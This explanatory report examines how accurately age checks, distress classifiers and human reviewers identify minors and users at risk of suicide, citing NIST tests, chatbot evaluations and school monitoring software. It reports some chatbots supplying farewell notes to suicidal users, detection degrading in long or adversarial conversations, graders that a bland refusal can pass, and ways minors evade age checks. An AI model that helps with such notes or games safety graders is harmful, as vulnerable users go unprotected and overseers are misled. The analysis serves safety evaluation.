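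These comparisons treat all flagged users alike, but a service can set a higher threshold for a harsher action, though it will then miss more true cases. To apply the rule to individuals, it also has to convert the classifier's scores into probabilities by checking how often users with each score are true cases. Pollanen proves that this recalibration cannot make the classifier better at telling true cases from false ones.

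Psychiatrists have long argued about whether low precision makes prediction useless. In Pokorny's study, 96.3% of high-risk predictions were false positives. Nielssen and colleagues conclude that services should stop basing suicide prevention on risk assessment and try to give every patient an adequate standard of care. Seyedsalehi and Fazel reply in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* (2024) that precision should be judged by what the prediction is used for. They argue that low precision may not be a problem if being classed as high risk does no harm and the help offered has other benefits.

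They cite calculations by Ross, Zuromski and colleagues, in *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*. For suicide attempts, a programme of safety planning and phone calls would be cost-effective with a precision of 0.8%, while cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs more, would need 1.7%. These figures cover costs and health benefits in American primary care, not the distress of a teenager whose parents get a false alarm. They also concern suicide attempts, not messages about suicide. Still, they suggest that 12% could be more than enough for a gentle offer of help.

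*Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* recommends comparing any classifier with two simple alternatives, treating everyone and treating no one. Under the table's assumptions, showing a banner to all 1,000,000 users would do more harm than good. But a chatbot can respond kindly and carefully to everyone, much as Nielssen and colleagues recommend for patients. This has almost no downside, so a service doesn't need a classifier to decide who receives it.

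Staff time also limits what a service can do. If reviewing each of the 11,335 flagged people took five minutes, a service would need about 24 full-time reviewers for every million users, or roughly 24,000 for a billion. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read. Raising the threshold would shorten the queue but leave out some people in danger.

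### Requiring both signals or accepting either

A service with two signals can require both before it acts, or act on either one. Requiring both improves precision but misses more people, and acting on either does the reverse.

Suppose a human reviewer recognises 80% of true cases and wrongly confirms 5% of false alarms. If the service acts only when the classifier flags someone and the reviewer agrees, it acts on 1,080 people in crisis and about 500 who are not. Precision rises from 12% to 68%, which is high enough even for a police response under the assumptions above, but 420 of the 1,500 people in crisis would not get that response.

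Suppose the reviewer could read everyone's conversations, and the service acted if either the reviewer or the classifier flagged a danger. The service would reach 1,470 of the 1,500, along with about 59,400 others, for a precision of just over 2%. That precision might be acceptable for showing a banner but not for alerting a relative.

These calculations assume that the classifier and the reviewer make unrelated mistakes. Since both work from the same text, a convincing piece of fiction could mislead both. If the reviewer wrongly confirmed 25% of the false flags instead of 5%, precision would fall from 68% to 30%. Reviewers help most when they can see information the classifier didn't use, such as the earlier chapters of a novel. ChatGPT alerts a trusted contact only when a reviewer agrees with an automated flag, which suits an action that can't be undone.

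Ash accepts either signal for a less disruptive action, offering crisis resources. The chatbot can offer them itself, and a separate classifier can also trigger them. In the 20,000 conversations that Stamatis and colleagues audited, clinicians confirmed 80 cases of suicidal thoughts or self-harm that the classifier had missed. The chatbot had offered crisis resources in 77 of them. This is good evidence that two systems can cover for each other, but clinicians in that part of the audit saw only conversations that the automated judge had flagged, so any case that the judge also missed would not appear among the 80.

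OpenAI's age gate also accepts either of two signals, a stated age between 13 and 17 or a prediction that the user is under 18. Few adults are likely to claim to be 15, so accepting the stated age adds few false positives. It could reduce the number of missed minors. If half of the minors in the worked example gave their real age and age prediction found 88% of the rest, the gate would miss 6,000 instead of 12,000.

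Combining age with a distress classifier is different, because being a teenager is not in itself a sign of crisis. If risk were equal at every age, acting only on flagged accounts in the teen mode would leave precision at 12% and reach 180 of the 1,500 people in crisis. Acting on every account that was either flagged or in the teen mode would reach about 1,370 of them but affect nearly 143,000 people.

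Even in families that have linked their accounts, a parent receives an alert only if the gate, the classifier and the reviewer all identify the case correctly. In the example where minors' risk is twice the average, 300 minors are in crisis. The gate recognises 264 of them, the classifier flags about 238 of those, and the reviewer confirms about 190.

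## How accurately age checks sort people

In the million-user example, one of the age gate's error rates came from another source and the other was an assumption. Independent tests offer better numbers, but most cover only age estimates made from a photo of someone's face. There is much less evidence on predicting age from behaviour, which is how ChatGPT looks for minors who give a false age.

### Facial age estimation under test

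The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, runs a public test of facial age estimation. Developers submit algorithms, and NIST tests them all on the same photos. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) used about eleven million photos of visa applicants, arrested people, travellers entering the United States and applicants at immigration offices. The results are updated regularly and covered 33 algorithms by August 2025.

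The usual measure of accuracy is mean absolute error, the average gap in years between the estimated age and the true one. Among 18- to 24-year-olds photographed in immigration offices, it ranged from 2.2 years for the most accurate algorithm to 5.9 for the least. On a set of visa photos covering all ages, the best algorithm's average error fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 2.6 in 2025.

Photo quality affects accuracy. An algorithm that the British company Yoti submitted in July 2025 had an average error for the same age group of 3.3 years on the immigration office photos, which have even lighting and a plain background, and 4.3 years on webcam photos from border crossings. A selfie taken in a dark bedroom is probably more like the webcam photos.

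### Why average error misleads near the limit

An age check with an average error of two or three years can pass a 17-year-old as 18, because an overestimate of less than one year is enough.

Suppose an algorithm's errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, with a standard deviation of three years. Its mean absolute error would be 2.4 years, among the best in the NIST test. The table shows how many people of each age would pass at two thresholds, assuming they are on average half a year past their last birthday, so 17-year-olds average 17.5.

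| True age | Pass if the estimate must be 18 or over | Pass if the estimate must be 25 or over |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 31% | 0.2% |
| 17 | 43% | 0.6% |
| 18 | 57% | 1.5% |
| 21 | 88% | 12% |
| 25 | 99% | 57% |
| 30 | Nearly 100% | 97% |

With the threshold at 18, the check passes nearly a third of 16-year-olds and more than 40% of 17-year-olds. It also rejects 43% of 18-year-olds.

Services can reduce the first problem with a *buffer*, a margin between the legal age and the estimated age required to pass. Under a rule called Challenge 25, anyone who looks 25 or over passes, and everyone else has to prove their age in another way, usually with a document. In the example, almost no minors pass on their face alone, but the share of 18- to 24-year-olds who need further proof rises from 17% to 83%.

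Real algorithms pass more minors than this bell curve implies. Two algorithms in the NIST test had an average error of 2.4 years on the immigration office photos, yet at a threshold of 25 they passed 4.2% and 5.1% of 17-year-olds, roughly seven and eight times the 0.6% in the example. This is probably because their estimates are close for most people but far too high for a few. Mean absolute error doesn't show this because it averages the errors across everyone and ignores whether each estimate was too high or too low. Hanaoka and colleagues consider it the wrong measure for checks against an age limit.

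A service that chooses an age-estimation algorithm by its average error can end up with one that misses more minors. On the same photos, an algorithm from Innovatrics had a smaller average error than one from Idemia (2.3 years against 2.6), but passed twice as many 17-year-olds at a threshold of 25 (4.8% against 2.4%).

### What a buffer costs adults

NIST also measured how many adults each threshold would inconvenience. The figures below, from August 2025, are based on immigration office photos and assume a legal age of 18.

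| Algorithm | 17-year-olds who pass at 25 | 17-year-olds who pass at 28 | Adults asked for more proof at 25 | Adults asked for more proof at 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regula (July 2025) | 2.4% | 0.5% | 12.6% | 19.0% |
| Yoti (July 2025) | 6.7% | 1.9% | 9.2% | 15.2% |
| Dermalog (January 2025) | 15.2% | 4.1% | 12.5% | 21.0% |

Moving Yoti's threshold from 25 to 28 would cut the number of 17-year-olds who pass by more than two-thirds, but another 6% of all adults would have to prove their age. Dermalog's algorithm did worse than Regula's for minors and was barely better for adults, so a service can sometimes protect more children by choosing a better supplier.

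The adult percentages give equal weight to every age from 18 to 71, but most of the adults who have to provide more proof are the youngest. With Regula's algorithm and a threshold of 25, 96% of 18-year-olds and 88% of 20-year-olds would have to do so. On a service where half the adults were under 25, the overall figure would be far above 12.6%.

These results go out of date quickly. In May 2026, a newer Dermalog algorithm had the lowest false-positive rate in the Challenge 25 test, at 1.7% plus or minus one percentage point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

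### Errors by sex and place of birth

A single error rate can hide big differences between groups. At a threshold of 25, for example, Yoti's July 2025 algorithm passed 0.8% of boys aged 14 to 17 but 5.6% of girls the same age. Most of the algorithms passed more girls than boys, although one from Daon did the opposite.

Accuracy also varies with place of birth, which NIST uses as a rough stand-in for ethnicity. Innovatrics' June 2025 algorithm passed about 17% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa, which NIST defines as Ethiopia, Kenya, Somalia, Sudan and Tanzania. It passed about 2% of East African boys and 2% of Eastern European girls of the same age. Even Regula's algorithm, one of the best overall, passed about 7% of the East African girls.

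These girls therefore lose protection more often than other children, and their families could not tell this from the average. Biometric Update reported that such disparities were shrinking among the newest algorithms in 2026, but no algorithm is best for everyone. Singal (2026) pointed out in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* that the rankings change with the ages that matter most, the mix of people, the image resolution and the threshold, so a service needs results for users like its own.

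### Australia's trial at the age of 16

Before Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s took effect, the Albanese Government funded a trial of age checks. It announced that the trial had assessed more than 60 technologies from 48 suppliers and had shown age assurance to be effective. But the detailed results for facial age estimation are much less encouraging for an age limit of 16.

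The Age Check Certification Scheme, the British company that ran the trial, tested the systems mainly on school students. Its *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025) gives these combined results for six suppliers.

| True age | Passed as 16 or over |
|---|---|
| Under 13 | 25% |
| 13 | 38% |
| 14 | 59% |
| 15 | 73% |
| 16 | 86% |
| 17 | 91% |
| 18 | 98% |

These figures leave out two suppliers whose systems did consistently badly at this age limit, so the results for all suppliers were worse. The average error for 15-year-olds was only about three years, but the systems overestimated their ages far more often than they underestimated them. A 15-year-old can pass only if the system overestimates her age, so if the two kinds of error had been equally common, no more than half could have passed.

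The systems also refused 14% of 16-year-olds and 9% of 17-year-olds, who were old enough. The accompanying text gives lower rates, 8.5% and 2.6%.

In the Age Check Certification Scheme's results from seven suppliers, 47% of 11-year-olds and 63% of 12-year-olds passed a check for age 13. This is another inconsistency, because the scheme's discussion of buffers describes children of both ages as "reliably rejected" by that check.

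The Free Speech Union of Australia, an advocacy group, reanalysed the trial data and concluded that none of the systems was good enough for real use. It argued that one recommended system would treat over 40% of 10-year-olds as over 16. The group's verdict is harsher than the government's, but the trial's figures for young children support the group's main concern. The trial is good evidence that companies can deploy these systems on ordinary phones, but not that the systems can tell a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old.

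The company suggests a buffer above the age limit, so services with a limit of 16 might have to require an estimated age of at least 19. That would keep out more 15-year-olds but send many more people aged 16 to 18 to a second check. A buffer is harder to use at 16 than at 18 because younger users are less likely to have official identity documents, as the company notes, whereas most 22-year-olds can find some proof of age.

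The trial also found an average error of 2.55 years for people with the lightest skin and 3.01 years for those with the darkest. The company judged this acceptable because no group's error was far from the overall average. But average error cannot show whether children with darker skin are more likely to pass as 16. The company also acknowledged that it had tested too few First Nations people to draw conclusions about them.

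### Predicting age from behaviour

Age prediction uses signals of very different quality. The Age Assurance Technology Trial's volume on the subject lists electoral enrolment and school year alongside email metadata and patterns of device use. A child's school year indicates her age to within a year or so, which is much more precise than an estimate from device use.

People's writing can be just as ambiguous about their age. Mentions of a particular exam or a driving test narrow the range, but many conversations contain nothing so specific. Someone who wants to pass as an adult can also avoid mentioning school, which is easier than making her face look older.

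The best-known accuracy figure for ChatGPT's age check is the 12% miss rate from the million-user example, which the Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026. At that rate, about 12 million of ChatGPT's users under 18 would get the adult version.

Even so, 12% is better than the result for a selfie check with no buffer, which in the bell-curve example would pass about 23% of minors if there were equal numbers at each age from 13 to 17. We would expect a lower figure for OpenAI, because its policy of choosing the teen version when in doubt is a kind of buffer. Some of the misses may also be less serious than the total suggests. In the same example, about two-thirds of the minors who pass are 16 or 17.

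But a miss rate is hard to interpret without the error rate for adults. On the hypothetical service with one million users, a tenth of them minors, about 91% of the people in the teen version would be minors if the system wrongly restricted 1% of adults, but only 33% would be if it wrongly restricted 20%. OpenAI does not appear to have published an error rate for minors or adults since the Journal's report.

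The measured error rate also depends on which minors a company tests. The easiest to find are those who gave their real birth date, but age prediction is least needed for them. A teenager who claims to be 25 may use the service differently, and the company usually has no record of her true age. If OpenAI measured its 12% error rate on teenagers who gave their real age, the rate among those who lie could be higher.

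Adding a second check can let more minors through. Suppose age prediction correctly restricts 88% of minors, all of those restricted try ChatGPT's selfie check to leave the teen version, and the check wrongly passes 10% of them. Another 8.8% of minors would then reach the adult version, raising the total from 12% to nearly 21%. Most teenagers probably wouldn't try, but those who look oldest have the most reason to.

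### What happens outside the laboratory

NIST tests the algorithms on stored photos, not in live sessions, where a user can try again after failing. Retrying could help a minor pass because estimates vary between photos. Hanaoka and colleagues tested the algorithms on 1,991 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself daily for years in much the same pose. The estimates changed from day to day by one to three years on average, depending on the algorithm.

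In the bell-curve example, a 17-year-old has a 43% chance of passing at a threshold of 18. Three independent attempts would raise that to 82%. The true increase would be smaller, because part of the error comes from the person's face and doesn't change between photos. The algorithms nearly always overestimated Kalina's age, often by about five years. A child whose age is overestimated as consistently could pass repeatedly without trying to deceive anyone.

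NIST also does not test disguises or make-up. In one short video, the algorithms tended to give higher ages when the subject wore thick-rimmed glasses, which a teenager could easily borrow.

She could also have someone older take the check for her. Many services run a liveness check, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera rather than a photo or a mask. If her older brother takes the selfie, he passes this test because he is a real person, and the algorithm may estimate his age correctly. The same problem arises if she borrows his identity card or uses an account that he has already verified. To catch this, the service would have to keep confirming that the person using the account is the one who passed the check.

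A child can also avoid the check, for example by using ChatGPT without signing in. Other platforms may run their checks only after a particular event. According to the Age Check Certification Scheme, Meta typically used facial estimation in 2025 when someone tried to change their date of birth. A 12-year-old who claimed to be 25 when she joined Instagram would have no reason to change her date of birth, so she would not trigger that check.

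The share of underage users who have to take an age check can matter more than the check's accuracy. If a check correctly stopped 95% of the minors it examined, but only 30% of underage users had to take it, it would stop 28.5% of them. Doubling the share who took the check would raise that figure to 57%, while making the check perfectly accurate would raise it only to 30%. The accuracy of the systems in Australia's trial therefore does not show how many children kept their accounts under the country's law.

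## How accurately classifiers detect distress and danger in conversations

Classifiers that detect danger are harder to test than age checks, because researchers can compare an age estimate with a known date of birth, but no record shows whether someone who types "I can't do this any more" is in danger. Medical researchers address this problem by following people over time and counting suicides and attempts, but their predictions have been poor even with full health records.

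### Predicting suicide from health records

*Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019) reviewed 64 models, tested on more than 14 million people. Most had good overall accuracy, but in most of them no more than 1% of the people labelled high-risk died by suicide.

Newer methods have improved on this only a little. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization* tested a transformer, the kind of neural network that underlies chatbots. Of the 5% of patients with the highest predicted risk, 0.2% died by suicide within a week of leaving hospital and 1.6% within 180 days. Precision is higher for suicide attempts because they are more common than deaths, but making models more complex still adds little. In *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*, the most complex model had a precision of 11.1% for attempts among the 1% of cases it ranked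 highest, compared with 10.4% for a much simpler model.

Two reviews from 2025 disagree about how to interpret such results. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* pooled 53 studies and found a precision of 6% to 17%, no better than that of the older questionnaires. It concluded that the models are too inaccurate to use for screening or for deciding whom to treat. Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, were more hopeful. Researchers had tested only 8% of the 167 models in their review on new patients, but five of those did well.

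The disagreement is partly about what it means for a model to do well. Seyedsalehi and colleagues' criteria include whether a model's probabilities are accurate. For example, about 1% of the people given a 1% risk should go on to harm themselves. A model can meet this criterion and still place most of the people who later die in its low-risk group.

*Prediction of suicide attempts using clinician assessment, patient self-report, and electronic health records* followed patients after a visit to an emergency department and found that their own answers about how they felt predicted suicide attempts better than their health records did. Of the quarter with the highest predicted risk, 31% attempted suicide within a month. The paper's figures imply a rate of about 12% for all the patients, so the group as a whole was already at very high risk.

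### Recognising what someone has said

A conversation classifier has an easier task because it only has to recognise whether a message expresses suicidal thoughts. The evidence is in the text, so a human reader can check the answer, but the classifier's accuracy is then measured against that reader's opinion.

Language models can be worse at detecting past suicidal thoughts than current ones. *CRADLE Bench* (2025), a set of texts labelled by clinicians, separates the two. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, found 91% of the texts that expressed current, active suicidal thoughts, with a precision of 86%, but only 55% of those that described past active thoughts. Five of the eight models tested found no cases of a past passive wish to be dead, though the test seems to have included only about four. The models tested are also now old.

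A model that misses the "past" label may have flagged the text as a current crisis instead. A service could then tell a relative that a woman is in danger when she was describing a crisis from ten years ago.

Many people never state suicidal thoughts directly. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) contrasts explicit statements with implicit ones, such as "The world would be better off without me", and proposes measuring how much lower a detector's recall is on implicit statements. A single recall figure can hide this difference if most test messages are explicit.

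### Slang, jokes and fiction

Local slang makes indirect distress harder to recognise. For *VEILED-SH*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2026) built a test of 10,003 messages, mostly from Singaporean sources. The mental health workers who advised them pointed to expressions young people use, such as "sewer slide" for suicide and "barcode" for self-harm scars. A classifier trained on clinical language could easily take these terms literally.

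Language models rewrote well over half of the test's messages to suit settings such as a counselling chat or a search box. When two of the researchers checked a sample, about one rewrite in ten had changed how serious the message seemed. The test scores chatbots' replies, so it also doesn't give a recall figure for each language or dialect. A service would need those figures to know whether its classifier misses more people who write in Singaporean English than in American English.

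Private codes are even harder to detect because training data can't include them. But when Ash's classifier missed the code of shapes and colours, the chatbot itself interpreted it correctly and offered crisis resources.

Jokes tend to cause false alarms. In 2023, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee wrote an offensive joke about killing people to classmates who had been teasing her about her complexion. School monitoring software flagged it, and police arrested her that morning. The software had correctly detected a sentence about killing, but it lacked the context of the earlier teasing, which would have helped a reader interpret the sentence.

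Fiction can cause false alarms, but it can also hide real danger, because someone may describe his own plans as a character's. According to Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026), most models in the Transluce evaluation mentioned earlier were too willing to help with suicide-related stories or farewell notes, even when the user's distress should have been clear. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and measured 14 kinds of behaviour in dozens of models.

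Sometimes a model urged the user to seek support and then supplied a farewell note. A test that only checks for a helpline number would count that response as a success.

Simulated users may not write like real ones. To reduce this problem, OpenAI and Anthropic scanned real chats and gave Transluce anonymised patterns from them, without sharing the chats themselves. But the patterns come only from chats that the scans found, so the simulations may also lack forms of distress that the scans missed.

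### Why long conversations are harder

Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, tested the effect of conversation length. They inserted 400 statements, with or without suicidal thoughts, into therapy transcripts and synthetic conversations, some at the start and others after up to 200 turns. Forty-nine language models and eight clinicians judged which statements were suicidal. The researchers scored their answers by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and recall are both high.

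The clinicians averaged 0.86 both at the start and after 200 turns, while every family of models got worse as the conversation grew longer. Eight of the nine proprietary models still beat the clinicians at 200 turns, so a service shouldn't assume that a human reading the same text would do better.

The researchers tested the twelve best models in conversations of up to 1,500 turns and found that the decline depended on the content of the earlier conversation as well as its length. Performance fell most after text designed to mislead the model. Repeating the instructions just before the decision recovered 89% of the lost performance in therapy conversations, but only 38% in an adversarial setting. This favours using a separate classifier, which can receive its instructions with every message, over relying on the chatbot to keep following them.

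The result fits what OpenAI had seen in practice. Its *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when a user first mentions suicide, then give an unsafe answer many messages later. It also said that a classifier meant to block harmful content had sometimes underestimated its severity, and that the company was adjusting the thresholds.

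The opinion article *It is the journey not the destination* argues that people can get worse over days or weeks through lost sleep, compulsive use and withdrawal from others, even if the chatbot never writes anything overtly unsafe. If so, a classifier looking for suicidal statements would flag such a person late or never. Hours of use might be a better signal, but it would also flag the many people who use chatbots all day for work.

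### Good replies don't prove good detection

Most figures that chatbot companies publish measure how well the chatbot replies, but people often mistake them for evidence that the company can detect users in danger.

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its updated GPT-5 model complied with the company's rules in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. Clinicians who compared its replies with those of the older GPT-4o found 52% fewer undesirable ones. But every conversation in the compliance test was already known to be about suicide or self-harm, so the test couldn't measure how many such conversations OpenAI's detectors would miss among millions of ordinary ones.

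OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the pass rate for replies to messages expressing an intent to self-harm rose from 87.4% to 93.3%. An automated grader passed a reply if it contained nothing that OpenAI's policies forbid, so a model could pass by giving a bland refusal without detecting the user's distress.

OpenAI also estimated that replies breaking its rules had fallen by 65% in real conversations about suicide and self-harm. It used detectors to find those conversations, so the estimate presumably leaves out any they missed. If ChatGPT handles the missed conversations worst, which seems plausible, the real improvement was smaller. The company did not publish the precision or recall of its detectors.

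OpenAI's results from May 2026 are even harder to interpret because the company gave no starting rates. It said that safe replies in long conversations had improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. When the warning signs were spread over several conversations, the gains were 39% and 52%, respectively. A 50% gain could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

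If the 50% gain is relative, ChatGPT had previously given the safe reply in at most two-thirds of the long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, because the new rate can't exceed 100%. OpenAI chose difficult cases, so ChatGPT probably gave the safe reply more often in everyday use.

Anthropic published similar tests in late 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 replied appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk, but in only 86% of longer scenarios. Anthropic did not report precision or recall for the separate classifier that triggers its crisis banner. All these models are now several versions old, and newer ones may well do better.

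Even a perfect system would probably score below 100%, because experts disagree about the right answer. Clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. If they judged independently and were equally accurate, each was right about 82% to 87% of the time. A flawless grader would then appear to be wrong about one reply in six when compared with a single clinician. A rise from 91% to 94% on such a test may therefore mean little.

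People seem to agree more readily on whether a risk is present than on what to say about it. In the Ash audit, clinicians agreed in 97% of cases on whether a conversation involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm and whether the user had received crisis resources. When Tan and colleagues asked six practitioners to label the intent and purpose of 30 indirect messages and recommend a response, any two people in the same profession shared only about half their labels.

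Chatbots differ most on questions of intermediate suicide risk. A 2025 study reported in Psychiatric News' *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries* (2025) found that chatbots could avoid direct answers to the riskiest questions but were less consistent at intermediate risk. When Stamatis and colleagues repeated the test with newer models, GPT-5.2 answered medium-risk questions directly 66% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash did so 13% of the time. A direct answer may be what a worried parent or a student needs, so neither figure is an error rate.

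### What human reviewers found in real use

In the audit of Ash by Stamatis and colleagues, clinicians reviewed a random sample that, unusually, included conversations no detector had flagged. The automated judge found all six true cases in the sample, but with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for its recall extends down to 54%.

The audit also gives a rough upper limit on the share of true cases that Ash's live classifier detects. The judge flagged 800 of the 20,000 conversations, and the live classifier had flagged 456 of those. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and confirmed 80 true cases. If all 456 were true cases, the live classifier found 85% of the true cases among the 800. If only half were, it found 74%.

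Clinicians' limited time affected the results. The judge read each conversation four times, and in September 2025 clinicians reviewed every conversation that it flagged at least once and the live classifier missed. This produced more false alarms than they could keep up with, so in December they reviewed only conversations flagged at least three times. The change seems to have missed little of importance, because clinicians had found no case in which Ash failed to offer help among the September conversations flagged only once or twice. All the conversations came from users who had agreed to share them for research, and these users may write more openly than others.

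Thousands of American school districts use software that monitors what students write on school accounts. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) describes an Associated Press analysis of alerts from one such product, Gaggle, in Lawrence, Kansas. Gaggle reported more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues. More than 200 of these false alarms came from homework. One student said the software had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

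Gaggle's precision in Lawrence was therefore a little over a third across concerns that included violence, nudity and self-harm, well above the 12% in the million-user example. But the officials' records cover only cases that Gaggle flagged, so they can't be used to count the students in danger it missed. Officials also credit the software with detecting dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, which parents would weigh heavily against a few hundred needless alerts.

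*Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, a press investigation, found that in another district Gaggle issued alerts about nearly 2,200 students in a year, about 10% of enrolment. At the district's arts school, the figure was about one in four. Creative writing could explain some of the difference, and one student there was called to the principal's office over a mildly violent short story. The arts students might also have more problems or write more.

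In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. These counts don't show whether the alerts were correct. Some of the hospitalised students may have been in great danger, while others may have been frightened and hospitalised over something they didn't mean. A lawyer quoted by Lurye said that many children remember such examinations as traumatic.

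Gaggle told school districts that it had saved the lives of 5,790 students between 2018 and 2023. EFF, an American digital rights group, objects that the company designed the measure itself. A count of alerts is not enough to establish how many lives were saved, because it does not show what the students would have done without the alerts.

### Whether detection changes what people do

The best evidence that a response to machine-detected risk can change behaviour comes from Koko, an app where people share their troubles and get support from other users. In 2017, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock randomly assigned 39,450 new users to two groups (*Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*). Of the 29,304 who wrote a post, Koko classified 1,580 as in crisis. Classifiers decided the clearest cases by themselves, and three trained moderators reviewed the others.

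Everyone flagged saw a list of crisis services. People in the treatment group were also asked how likely they were to use the list. Those who didn't answer "very likely" could choose what was putting them off and read a short reply. Someone afraid that a call would bring the police, for example, learned that this happens in fewer than 1% of cases. When Koko asked hours later whether people had tried any of the services, the treatment group reported 23% more use than the control group.

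The result is encouraging but has weaknesses. Only 41% of participants answered the follow-up questions, and those who didn't were slightly more likely to be at high risk. Use of crisis services was self-reported, and one of the three researchers co-founded Koko. The main limitation is that both groups had been flagged and saw the list, so the trial tested only the extra conversation about barriers and didn't measure the effect of detection or a helpline banner alone.

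In a test on more than 10,000 posts, Koko's classifiers had a recall of 64% and a precision of 90%. But about a third of the people flagged in Koko's trial said they weren't in crisis. Half of those said Koko had made a mistake, and the other half said they had written about someone else.

Part of the gap may arise because crises were probably far more common in the test posts than on the app itself. The published error rates imply that about one in six test posts described a crisis. If only 5% of live posts did, the same classifiers would have a precision of about 63%, close to the 66% of people who said they were in crisis. The match could be a coincidence, since moderators also checked the uncertain cases. Some of the gap may also exist because people in crisis denied it. Among those who said Koko was mistaken and later answered the follow-up, 41% reported using a crisis service.

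A later Dutch trial modelled on Koko's was less successful. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, recruited 1,222 people who had severe suicidal thoughts according to an online questionnaire and were not inclined to call the helpline. Half got a message addressing their own worry, and the rest got general advice. Of those who finished, 33.1% of the first group then used a direct link to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of the second, a difference that could easily be chance. The tailored message did make people say they were more likely to contact the helpline later.

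The Dutch trial recorded people's clicks, which are better evidence than their memories of what they did. Its results don't flatly contradict Koko's, because it measured immediate clicks, while Koko asked about the following hours. The Dutch participants' most common worry was that their problems weren't serious enough. Koko had deliberately left a similar reason out of its messages to avoid seeming to dismiss people's own judgement.

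In the Dutch study, about a third of each group used the helpline link when the final page offered only that link and an exit button. Ordinarily, fewer than 10% of people who take the questionnaire go on to the helpline's contact page. The study didn't set out to test this difference, and the comparison is loose because the participants were volunteers, but a prominent button may matter more than the wording around it.

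Detecting distress can also make things worse if the service responds badly. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) warns that a chatbot that withdraws from the conversation when someone mentions suicide may leave that person feeling dismissed or abandoned, and less willing to seek help again. If a classifier triggers this withdrawal, making it more sensitive would expose more people to that harm.

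Neither trial measured self-harm, suicide attempts or deaths. Using a helpline is a reasonable step towards safety, but someone can call and still be in danger, or close the banner and phone a friend instead. The Koko and Dutch services were both anonymous, which probably made some people more willing to be honest but prevented researchers from checking hospital records.

A trial that measured suicide attempts would need about 12,000 flagged chatbot users, nearly eight times as many as Koko flagged, for an 80% chance of detecting a fall of one-fifth. This assumes the users would attempt suicide at the same rate as the patients with the highest risk scores in *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits*, 5.4% of whom did so within 90 days. OpenAI estimates that more than a million ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week, so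 the harder problems are getting consent from people in a crisis and finding out what happened to them. Researchers could avoid withholding help by comparing two kinds of response, as the Koko trial did.

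## What test accounts found on Instagram, video platforms and ChatGPT

Even an accurate detector is of little use if the service doesn't apply it to the right accounts or users can easily bypass it. Researchers look for these failures with test accounts, which pose as a particular kind of user, such as a 13-year-old girl. Because the researchers invent the user, they know her age for certain, which the company usually doesn't. They can also send the same messages from two accounts that differ in only one respect.

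Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises*, a 2025 review of Instagram by academics and child-safety groups, compares using test accounts to crash-testing a car. A crash test shows whether an airbag opens, not how many people die on the roads. Similarly, a test account can show that a protection doesn't operate, but not how often real teenagers run into the problem or whether the protection reduces harm when it does operate.

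Failures are also easier to prove than successes. One message from an adult stranger reaching a teenager's account proves that the block can fail, but ten blocked messages don't prove that it always works. Most test accounts are also new, have no friends and follow a script, while recommendation systems respond to months of a user's habits. Meta raised this objection in 2024, when it called a Wall Street Journal test of Instagram "an artificial experiment".

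### Instagram Teen Accounts

In September 2024, Meta began moving Instagram users under 18 into Teen Accounts. These are private by default, limit who can send messages and filter sensitive content at the strictest setting. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to relax the settings.

Arturo Béjar, a former engineering leader at Meta and now one of its critics, tested these and older protections in March 2025, and again that June and July with Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group at New York University and Northeastern University. From a list of 53 safety announcements on Meta's website, they tested 47 and left out six that weren't mainly about safety or didn't suit the method.

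The testers rated 30 tools (64%) red because the tools were no longer available or the testers could get round them in under three minutes. They rated nine (19%) yellow because the tools worked but had serious limitations. The other eight (17%) worked as Meta described.

The 64% includes nine red tools that the testers couldn't trigger at all and that Meta seems to have discontinued. Without those nine, 21 of the remaining 38 tools (55%) failed. The ratings were also strict, since a tool that reduced harm without preventing it could get no better than yellow. Every tool had equal weight, so a minor reminder counted as much as the block on messages from adult strangers.

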